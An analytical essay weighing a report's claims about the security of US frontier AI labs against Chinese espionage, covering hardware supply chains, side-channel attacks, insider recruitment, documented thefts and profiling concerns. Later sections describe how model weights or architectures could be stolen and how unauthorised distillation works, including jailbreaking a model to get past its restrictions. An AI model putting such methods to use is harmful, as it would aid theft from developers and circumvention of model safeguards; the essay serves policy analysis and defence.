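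None of this shows that China has tampered with ASPEED's chips. Harris and Harris say that one should "expect" ASPEED to be a target already, which is a reasonable inference about China's interests but not evidence that China has succeeded. ASPEED is also a Taiwanese company, so it is not under Beijing's control. But an attacker would not necessarily have to infiltrate the factory, because a chip made exactly as intended can still have flaws to exploit. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found several ordinary weaknesses in BMCs, including ways to move from the controller into the server and insecure remote connections that can give an outsider full access.

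The NIST draft is the best independent support for this part of Gladstone's case. It also warns that hostile states target servers, chips and networking equipment to install back doors, and that demand for AI hardware has produced a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. However, the draft is an analysis of threats and does not report an inspection of equipment at AI data centres. It also leaves the building, power and cooling to a separate project, so it does not test the finding from the November visit.

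Checking equipment on arrival would help, but Harris and Harris do not think it would be enough against a country that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to installation. They concede that perfect security is impossible and that moving the important supply chains would take years. As a more manageable step, they suggest replacing the BMC with a simple chip from a trusted source that engineers could easily inspect.

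### Side channels and the power-use demonstration

Even equipment that nobody has tampered with gives off signals. A side-channel attack recovers information from these signals, which include a machine's power use, sound and vibration. TEMPEST refers to side-channel attacks that use emissions, and to the defences against them.

Harris and Harris saw a live demonstration of an attack that reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware running it. A model's architecture is its design, including the number of layers and how they connect, but not its weights. Someone who learned the architecture would still have to train a model, but a frontier lab's unpublished design could be useful to them.

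The demonstration falls far short of the theft of frontier weights in other ways. A frontier model runs across many chips at once, often alongside other work, and an attacker would have to separate the relevant signals. The published account does not give the size of the small model, how the attackers measured its power use, or how often the method worked. It establishes little more than that power use can reveal something about a model.

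The usual objection to stealing weights this way is that the signals carry too little information. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains eight trillion bits, which would take more than 250 years to copy over a channel carrying a thousand bits per second. The same channel could carry a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second, and the key might let a thief unlock a copy of the weights obtained some other way. This is why people worry more often about TEMPEST being used to steal keys. A channel a thousand times faster could copy the whole model in about three months, so the risk to weights depends heavily on what speeds the best intelligence services can reach.

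Harris and Harris think those services may be far ahead of what the public literature suggests. They judge it "plausible" that some hostile states could extract weights directly under certain conditions. Their reasons are redacted, and the demonstration is the only indication they felt able to share. "Plausible" is fair because nobody outside can rule the capability out, but it is much weaker than the "almost certainly" they use for penetration of the labs.

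On The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris gave a more concrete example from published research. Malicious software on a computer with no network connection reads the memory in a particular pattern, which produces faint radio signals that a receiver a few feet away can pick up. Harris imagined a visitor in a data centre's reception area using a phone to collect data through the wall. The radio signal only carries data out, so the attacker would first need another way to get the software onto the machine.

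A few feet of empty space between the servers and the wall would help against such a receiver. This gap is easy to include in the original design but expensive to add later, when it may require demolishing part of the building. Other standard defences include metal shielding, controlled zones around sensitive equipment, and fibre-optic cable in place of copper. Harris and Harris conclude that retrofitting cannot bring existing sites up to proper TEMPEST standards. Edouard Harris warned Perrigo that the country could end up with dozens of "stranded assets", data centres that nobody can make secure enough for the most important work.

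### How long SL4 and SL5 would take

A single AI security expert, who often works with the frontier labs, told Harris and Harris that reaching RAND's SL4 would take at least 18 to 24 months and a "massive investment" from the main companies. The expert thought the next generation of models might already need SL4, in which case those models would arrive before the labs had reached that level of security.

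A company that started when the report was published in April 2025 would have reached SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. This estimate rests on one unnamed expert's judgement, and there is no published breakdown of the work. A company might reach SL4 faster with government help or by protecting a single small cluster first.

Several specialists in physical and personnel security agreed with the expert that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. RAND's measures for SL5 include a completely isolated network for the weights, regular inspections of devices, and formal verification of key hardware, meaning mathematical proof that a design behaves as specified. A former officer of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, told Harris and Harris that even people who understand cybersecurity underestimate the difficulty. Another former cyber operative said current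 clusters were nowhere near the standard, and knew of no ultra-secure project of comparable size.

Each of the new buildings could take well over a year to construct and would also need suitable chips. Harris and Harris warned in 2025 that manufacturers were already settling chip designs for 2026 and beyond. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, argue that protecting AI weights from foreign adversaries would require unprecedented security.

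The claim that new buildings are necessary is more persuasive than the timetable, because spacing, shielding and the origin of components are hard to change once a site is running. Harris and Harris allow for a crisis in which the government would have to upgrade existing sites quickly, but they think this would involve painful choices between speed and security. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson wrote that established standards and best practices specifically for AI data centre security were still lacking, which left companies without an agreed official target to build towards.

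### How sabotage could lead to theft

RAND's scale does not cover sabotage. An adversary that could not get into an SL5 site might still destroy something the site needed, and the lab might then have to move its most important work somewhere less secure. Harris and Harris describe this link between sabotage and theft in a footnote.

They present this as a possibility and give no example of it happening. The argument also depends on the lab having one site that is much safer than its others. If all the labs' current data centres are as weak as the report claims, an adversary would gain little by forcing a move from one to another. The danger would grow once a lab or the government had built a single highly secure site and had no comparable site to move to.

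The argument depends on time pressure, because a lab that could stop for a year would not need to move anything. Harris and Harris expect that labs in a race with China could not stop for that long, and they point out that Chinese manufacturers make many of the parts that a damaged American site would need. They predict that deliveries of Chinese generators and transformers will slow down as China diverts equipment to its own projects. The diversion would be hard to confirm because ordinary shortages would look much the same, and Harris and Harris expect people to attribute the delays to high demand and shipping problems.

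Splitting the work between several surviving sites might avoid a complete stop, but it would create other weaknesses. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic between data centres that train a model together. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even private fibre-optic links between sites were highly vulnerable to established state methods, which they did not make public. A second site with equally strong protection would be better, though the lab would have to build it before the first one failed.

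## Judgements of former intelligence officers about Chinese penetration

The best-known claim in the 2025 report is that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Behind it lies the possibility that a lab could lose its methods through its staff, even in a perfectly shielded building. Among the former officials on whom Harris and Harris rely, a single former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, came closest to this wording. He told them that all the labs were almost certainly "severely penetrated".

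American intelligence agencies normally use "almost certainly" only for probabilities of 95 per cent or more. Harris and Harris put no number on the phrase, but many readers in Washington will interpret it that way.

### The argument in steps

Harris and Harris spread their reasoning over several chapters. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. China wants what the labs have, and its services are skilled enough to take it. There is public evidence for this, including court cases and known intrusions, and few people dispute it.
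2. The labs defend themselves poorly. The evidence is testimony from insiders, most of them anonymous.
3. Many of the labs' researchers come from abroad, and many are Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate. A senior researcher at a leading lab put the foreign-born share at "well over 50%", but for Chinese nationals said only "a pretty high portion".
4. The MSS puts pressure on people through their relatives and property in China. Former intelligence officers who worked against the practice describe it from experience, so this is professional judgement with some public evidence behind it.
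5. A valuable secret can fit into a ten-minute conversation, so an employee under pressure would not need to copy a file. This is the opinion of current and former lab researchers.
6. One should therefore assume that China has already penetrated the labs. This is an inference from the other steps, strengthened by the professional judgement of former officials.

The premises are plausible, and most are probably true. Together they establish that China has good reason to recruit someone inside a lab and a way to do it, but not that it has succeeded. Harris and Harris offer no public case of a Chinese agent at a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

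The estimate about staff would be the easiest to check, because the labs could publish figures from their personnel records. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, told a hearing on 25 June that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States were of Chinese origin, according to the transcript, *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). This rough figure makes the senior researcher's description believable, but "Chinese origin" also covers American citizens, including people who may have no close family left in China.

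### Pressure through family and property

Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the pressure usually starts small. A relative in China might lose access to some healthcare or miss a promotion. If the target still refuses to help, the authorities may confiscate property, imprison relatives or make them disappear, and physically intimidate the target in the United States. Harris and Harris add that China does this to some American citizens of Chinese origin as well as its own nationals.

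A former senior national security executive described a power cut in Oakland that knocked out the internet on most of the Berkeley campus. The resident assistant of one dormitory told counterintelligence staff that the Chinese students there were panicking, apparently because they had to check in at set times. If they missed a check-in, the executive said, "maybe your mom's insulin medicine doesn't show up".

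The story passed through several people before it reached print, and the insulin seems to be the executive's illustration. If the rest is accurate, it is evidence that China closely monitors some students abroad. A student who has to report in is not necessarily collecting intelligence, although the executive called these students "operatives", and none of them is said to have worked at an AI lab.

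A former senior intelligence official said there were non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students in China. The account leaves out the dates, the subject of the research and whether an employee or a hacker stole it. But if the material did circulate widely, it should have left traces that Google could look for.

David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every citizen to cooperate with the state "when called upon", and he stressed those last words. Under the law, a Chinese employee could face such a demand, but the law doesn't show how often the Ministry of State Security makes one.

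Former officials do not fully agree about whom the MSS targets. Harris and Harris write that it targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of the highest national policy. In a footnote they acknowledge that public sources tend to emphasise nationality instead, but say that several former defence and intelligence officers were "very clear" that ethnicity came first. At the hearing Jill Tokuda, a Democratic member, cited the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as saying nearly the opposite, that Chinese agencies do not use ethnicity as a primary criterion and choose people for their access, clearance or expertise.

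Shedd's answer to Tokuda is the most convincing account of the three. He thought Chinese services started from what they needed to obtain and did not choose targets strictly by ethnicity, but that they pressed hardest where they had the most leverage, which often meant people of Chinese descent. He also noted that China had recruited people with no Chinese background, including at the CIA. On this account, employees are worth recruiting for their access, and family in China is one of several ways to recruit them.

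### From opportunity to near-certainty

Whether the argument supports a phrase as strong as "almost certainly" depends heavily on how likely the MSS is to have recruited any one employee. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab employs 300 people whom the MSS could pressure through family or property, and that each has the same independent chance *p* of having been recruited. The chance that the lab contains at least one informant is then 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 95 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, but about 26 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent.

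Harris and Harris make the claim about every frontier lab, which is less likely to be true than the same claim about a single lab. If there were five such labs, each with a 95 per cent chance of containing an informant, the chance that all five did would be about 77 per cent. Counting hackers and recruits with no ties to China would raise that figure. Someone with grounds to think that recruitment is common could therefore reasonably be almost certain, but Harris and Harris publish no estimate of how common it is.

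The best reason to give weight to former counterintelligence officers' judgement is that they have seen cases that never reached a court. But a reader cannot tell whether the former defence official knew of an agent at a particular lab or was reasoning from what he had seen in other industries. He had also left government, and the labs became major intelligence targets only recently. People who have spent their careers on espionage may also be quick to suspect it. In his written testimony, for example, Shedd (2026) called theft a "much more credible explanation" of China's economic rise than its planning or its manufacturing strength.

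It is also unclear how many former officials made this judgement. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, told Harris and Harris that legislators would want to "shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one lab "might be". He meant moving the most sensitive work out of the companies. The former defence official also said that legislators would demand tighter controls if they understood the danger. The two remarks are similar enough that they could come from the same man. The executive's "might be" is also much weaker than "almost certainly".

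Other writers have since repeated the judgement in altered form. Arnold's *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) cites Gladstone for the view that Chinese intelligence "probably" already has access to the labs' intellectual property, including model weights. This version is less certain than the original, but it extends the claim from having people or access inside the labs to having the weights. Arnold, a political scientist, presents no new evidence of penetration at a lab, so his article should not count as a second source.

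### The claim that there is no American lead

Harris and Harris also write that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". They use this idea in two ways. One concerns last-minute theft and sabotage, which some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former National Security Agency officers, considered the most likely outcome. In this sense, the United States may well be ahead today but would lose its lead if a determined theft were attempted. This claim assumes only that the labs could not stop the theft.

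The other version is that the lead is already gone because Beijing knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets. If this is meant as fact and not just as a planning assumption, it requires far more than penetration. Even if it is almost certain that China has somebody in every lab, it could still be unlikely that it knows every secret. An informant on one team learns what that team knows, and perhaps what colleagues say over lunch. To know everything, China would need sources across all the labs who kept up with each new method, and Chinese companies would need to receive the results quickly.

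Comparing finished American and Chinese models offers a partial check on these judgements. On a combined index of capabilities from the research organisation Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap may have narrowed since. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi-K3 in July 2026. According to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and tied or lost on the rest.

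However, Chinese companies have fewer chips, so the lag in their models does not prove that they know less about how to build them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing power at more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company that knew every American method could still fall behind with a tenth of the hardware. One could even argue that a gap of a few months is surprisingly small for companies so short of chips, and that they must be getting good methods from somewhere. Espionage is one possible source among several.

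### What DeepSeek's progress can show

DeepSeek is the most useful test case because it has published so much of its work. Harris and Harris call the three techniques in DeepSeek-V3 "exactly the kinds of advantages" that American labs develop internally. But here a Chinese company had valuable methods of its own and made them public.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) explains where three of the model's techniques came from. DeepSeek had already used the first two in its previous model. The first is a version of "mixture of experts", which divides a model into many specialised parts and uses only a few at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters (its weights), but only 37 billion are active for each token, a word or piece of a word. The second technique saves memory by compressing the model's working record of the text it has already read. The third trains the model to predict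 several tokens ahead instead of only the next one, and DeepSeek adapted it from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues.

Other engineering kept the cost down. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at lower precision and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while they exchanged data. It reported that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price, not counting earlier research and experiments. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, says in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* that many of these approaches were not new but that combining them was "a remarkable feat". Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, likewise said DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's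 published work.

None of this rules out the theft of something that DeepSeek did not publish, such as a recipe for preparing training data. Harris and Harris name DeepSeek among the smaller companies that have probably received stolen secrets. They also write that its models make it "clear" that China is making significant, independent progress, and both statements could be true. Harris and Harris do not argue that DeepSeek's speed proves theft, but readers who have just learned that the labs are insecure may well draw that conclusion.

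DeepSeek's R1, the model that is most tempting to attribute to espionage, appeared within the time OpenAI had predicted a competitor would need to catch up. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI gave this account at a conference in June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). Before OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which could work through a problem at length before answering, it told senior US officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek matched it with R1 five months later. Mulligan called this "jarring" because the first company to catch up was Chinese. OpenAI's forecast presumably assumed ordinary competition, not espionage.

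DeepSeek also published how it trained R1, mainly by rewarding the model for correct answers and letting it find its own way to them. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* article that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had probably taken in some AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not be completely sure that R1 had not copied such examples, but results from other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested to him that the training method was good enough without them.

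David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). Distillation requires only a model's answers, which any customer can obtain. If Sacks was right, DeepSeek had a faster way to develop its model that did not require a spy inside OpenAI.

A short calculation shows what these alternatives do to the case for theft. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that, before R1 appeared, someone thought there was a 30 per cent chance that DeepSeek had useful stolen secrets. Suppose also that each possible route had the following chance of being enough, by itself, for DeepSeek to catch up quickly:

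| Route | Illustrative chance that it would be enough |
|---|---|
| Independent work | 30% |
| Open publication | 30% |
| Distillation | 20% |
| Stolen secrets, if DeepSeek had them | 50% |

If the routes are independent, the chance of catching up without theft is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about 61 per cent. With theft as well, it is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5), or about 80 per cent. Catching up quickly is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with theft as without it. Multiplying the original odds of 30 to 70 by 1.3 raises the probability of theft from 30 per cent to about 36 per cent.

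If the three other routes together had given DeepSeek only a 10 per cent chance of catching up, the same observation would be 5.5 times as likely with theft as without it, and the probability of theft would rise from 30 to about 70 per cent. The inference therefore depends on how good Chinese developers are without stolen secrets. Harris and Harris call them "genuine contenders, even absent espionage", which is a reason to treat DeepSeek's speed as weak evidence of theft.

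### What would count against the claim

A lab that finds no sign of espionage may still have been penetrated, because a good spy leaves no trace. At the June 2026 hearing, Shedd repeated a remark he attributed to the former attorney general Eric Holder, that companies affected by Chinese theft either know they have been compromised or don't. The remark is a fair warning to complacent executives. But if one applies it to every company, no investigation could clear a lab, so the claim no longer depends on evidence.

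Some findings would still justify lower confidence that China has penetrated the labs. The most useful would come from a review in which counterintelligence officers with access to staff, computer logs and classified reporting found no penetration at several labs. That result would be stronger evidence if the same reviewers had caught people whom the labs had secretly asked to pose as spies.

The claim that Beijing knows every secret is easier to test, because a single clear exception would refute it. For example, Chinese companies might spend months of scarce computing time on a problem that an American lab had privately solved, or a researcher who moved from a Chinese lab to an American one might find important methods that nobody at the old lab had known. Harris and Harris want US agencies to collect much more intelligence on Chinese AI research, which could reveal whether Chinese companies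 were using American secrets. It could also support the claim if it showed that a Chinese model reproduced an unpublished method down to its arbitrary details or mistakes, because independent discovery would be a poor explanation for such a match.

Harris and Harris may reply that a planner cannot wait for such evidence, and for some decisions that is right. A lab that tightens its controls because it wrongly assumes a leak loses some money and speed, but it may lose far more by wrongly assuming it is safe. This reasoning is much harder to accept when the precaution is to suspect particular employees, because a wrong assumption harms them.

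### The objection to treating ethnicity as a risk

John Yang, who heads the civil-rights organisation Asian Americans Advancing Justice, argued against ethnic suspicion at the House hearing in June 2026. He asked the committee to base policy on "specific, articulable evidence of conduct, not ancestry", and cited the Justice Department's China Initiative as a warning. He did not dispute that Chinese espionage was real.

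The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. In 2020 the official in charge of national security cases told all 94 US Attorneys' districts to bring cases of this kind. *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026) states that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants in the department's press releases from 2018 to 2021 were of Asian descent. Of 77 cases that *MIT Technology Review* examined, only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned scientists who had failed to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. The department has since ended the initiative.

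Case outcomes are stronger evidence of bias than the high share of Asian defendants, which a programme about China could produce without bias. Yang cites research on Economic Espionage Act prosecutions, including cases from before the initiative. In that research, defendants of Asian descent were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, to have all charges dropped, or to plead guilty only to false statements and receive probation. This suggests that prosecutors brought weaker cases against them.

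Yang also describes two older cases. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese American scientist accused in 1999 of passing nuclear secrets to China, spent nine months in solitary confinement before the judge apologised to him. In 2014 federal agents accused Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, of using a stolen password to take data about dams. She had told investigators that she last met a former classmate in 2011, when it was 2012, and prosecutors treated this as a false statement. They later dropped every charge, but her department still moved to dismiss her.

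The illustrative lab with 300 vulnerable employees shows why such mistakes are likely. Even if the MSS had recruited 1 per cent of them, enough to make penetration almost certain, a manager who treated all 300 as suspects would be wrong about roughly 297 of them, and would miss any spy outside the group. Tokuda called this a "self-imposed blind spot". Shedd agreed with her that the Chinese government gains a propaganda benefit when the United States appears to profile people by race.

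Suspicion can also drive away people the labs need. Yang points to a survey that found a widespread chilling effect among academics of Asian descent. Harris and Harris share part of this concern, writing that Chinese researchers "have been invaluable to American tech for generations" and that their work will continue to help the United States compete with China. Their recommendation is to "vet, clear, and hire" the best people from abroad. They suggest expanding Limited Access Authorization, a programme that helps US national laboratories employ foreign scientists, and creating a clearance process that is faster and better than the government's.

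This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the report wants to exclude Chinese researchers, but a less complete answer to Yang. The vetting would include detailed questions about where employees have travelled and where their relatives live, followed by continuous monitoring and possibly inspection of personal phones and laptops. Harris and Harris also want an executive order that would protect labs from wrongful termination lawsuits when they dismiss people based on these checks. Someone could then lose a job because of where their parents live, with little chance to show that the suspicion was mistaken.

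Still, having close relatives under the control of a hostile state is different from belonging to an ethnic group. A lab could ask the same questions of employees with family in China, Russia or Iran, and question those with access to the most valuable secrets most closely. This approach would be closer than a rule about ethnicity to Shedd's account of how Chinese services choose their targets. It would not prevent every injustice, but it would spare the many Chinese Americans who have no close relatives under Beijing's control.

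At the hearing, Yang also proposed changing immigration law so that researchers could more easily become citizens and bring their families to the United States. This would take away the MSS's leverage without treating the employee as a suspect. It would help less for people with property or a large extended family in China, and it would require an act of Congress.

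## Documented thefts, intrusions and prosecutions

Harris and Harris cite several public cases in support of the insiders' claims. Three appear in court files, company notices or an official inquiry: phishing emails to OpenAI's staff, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, and the theft of a Microsoft signing key. The public knows of a fourth, an earlier breach at OpenAI, only through press reports. The evidence of a Chinese state role is strongest in the Microsoft case, which had the least to do with AI.

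### The OpenAI breach of 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story published in The Star and based on accounts from two people familiar with the incident. It is unclear how OpenAI discovered the intrusion.

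OpenAI told its staff that April, but not the public or the FBI. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* reports that the company decided against telling them because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and the company saw no threat to national security. It believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. That belief seems to depend on OpenAI's own inquiry, since the company did not call in the FBI.

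Harris and Harris link to a news report about the breach but do not blame China for it. The case still supports their argument that a lab can lose valuable methods without losing a model, since the hacker needed only to read employees' messages to one another. Fortune (2024) reports that the breach also led Leopold Aschenbrenner to send OpenAI's board his memo, in which he warned that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

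### The phishing emails and the group's name

Harris and Harris write that a Chinese hacking group called "Diplomatic Specter" has been spearphishing OpenAI employees, sending them deceptive emails tailored to each recipient. OpenAI's own notice about the emails, *SweetSpecter* (2024), uses a different name for the group.

The name "Diplomatic Specter" comes from *Operation Diplomatic Specter*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It refers to a spying campaign against at least seven government bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The spies' malicious programs included SweetSpecter. The same people may well have sent the emails to OpenAI, which said in its notice that SweetSpecter had previously focused on political targets in those three regions.

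Using the name Diplomatic Specter for the emails to AI experts makes the Chinese government's involvement look better established than it is. Unit 42 has high confidence that the group behind Diplomatic Specter works for Chinese state-aligned interests. Proofpoint, another security company, analysed the emails to AI experts in its *Security Brief*. It found signs that the attackers worked in Chinese and thought they were probably after non-public information about generative AI, but it could not link the campaign with high confidence to a specific state objective. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, repeated the mistaken name to a House committee a year later, in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026).

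The attackers wrote to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. They posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the document inside would have seen a list of error messages while a program called SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. The program would have let the attackers take screenshots and copy data from the computer.

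OpenAI learned of the emails from an outside security team in May 2024. It contacted the targets and found that its filters had already kept the messages out of their work inboxes. The attackers had also written to some personal accounts, which a company's filters do not normally protect, but OpenAI says the attempts failed and reports no loss. Proofpoint did not consider the malware sophisticated. The episode is good evidence that somebody, probably in China, wanted what OpenAI's technical staff knew, but little evidence of how the company would fare against China's best hackers.

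### The Google engineer

The case of Linwei Ding is the best documented. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied text from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 of them.

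The files described Google's custom AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They would have been useful to a company trying to build its own AI data centre. The trade secrets in the case did not include the weights of Gemini or any other model.

Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai, and he did not tell Google about the job offer or the company.

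Google already logged employees' file transfers, limited network access for staff who travelled to China, and compared login locations with badge scans at its doors. But it did not catch Ding until December 2023, when he uploaded more files during a trip to China. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Google still did not know about his earlier uploads. It found them three weeks later, after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The first upload was by then some nineteen months old. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

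The Google case supports Gladstone's view of insider threats better than any of its anonymous interviews. Edouard Harris had said that security was far worse at smaller labs than at large companies such as Google, but an ordinary engineer used a notes app to get past Google's controls for more than a year.

Ding's case is much weaker evidence of state espionage than of theft. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty on all fourteen counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*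 reports.

Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and that Zhisuan hoped to sell its services to state bodies. But this evidence came from the last months of 2023, and the uploads at the centre of the case had ended that spring. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* quotes Chhabria as saying it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his ruling that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and that the evidence suggested only that Ding had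 developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

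In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that had backed Zhisuan. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The law does not require a link to a foreign government, so the sanctions don't reverse the judge's finding.

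An acquittal does not prove that the Chinese state had no role, because criminal courts require far more certainty than intelligence agencies do. But people who cite the case often go beyond the evidence. Harris and Harris write that Ding "siphoned" the secrets to Chinese firms, but in the Justice Department's account of the trial, they went to his personal cloud account and his own computer. Mahmood told the House committee in April 2026 that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had "sparked" the thefts, but the Justice Department press release that Mahmood cites for this mentions no such encounter.

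### The Microsoft signing key

In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at more than twenty organisations, including the State and Commerce Departments. Login systems use this kind of secret key to create digital passes, so whoever holds it can forge passes and sign in as someone else. State Department staff noticed unusual activity in their email records and alerted Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the intrusion, attributed it to a group affiliated with the Chinese state and blamed avoidable mistakes by Microsoft. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

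Harris and Harris write that the key gave the hackers "full access to encrypted sensitive data from cloud servers", but investigators reported only access to email. Still, the case is strong evidence that Chinese state hackers can breach a leading American cloud company, and that the company may learn of it from a customer. Microsoft was also supplying OpenAI's computing power at the time, so it is reasonable to worry about the labs that depend on such companies, although there is no public evidence that the hackers used the key to reach a lab's models.

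### How distillation works

In 2026 the labs' most prominent public complaints against Chinese companies were about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A developer that distils an American model without permission works roughly as follows:

1. It gets access to the model through the same service that paying customers use. American labs do not offer their models in China, so it opens accounts under false identities or buys access from resellers.
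2. It sends the model huge numbers of prompts on the skills it wants to copy, such as programming. It may also use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.
3. It collects the answers and throws out the bad ones. Mahmood reports that, according to OpenAI, attackers now use its models for this filtering too.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to give the answers that the "teacher" gave.

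The fourth step is ordinary language-model training. If the teacher answered a prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)],

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token. The total falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in the formula. The student can have a different size and design, and it learns only what the teacher's answers reveal.

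Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the big AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series. The labs object to others distilling their models secretly and against their terms of service. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told the USCC that it was not certain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibited this.

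### The evidence on Chinese distillation

The labs published the first detailed figures. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, or about four-fifths. Across all the accounts, the average was fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would make any one account hard to distinguish from a busy customer's. The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy its models. Google and xAI have made similar accusations, according to Mahmood.

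The White House made the same charge on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He wrote that the attackers used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The denial is weak evidence either way, because a government would probably issue one whether or not the charge was true.

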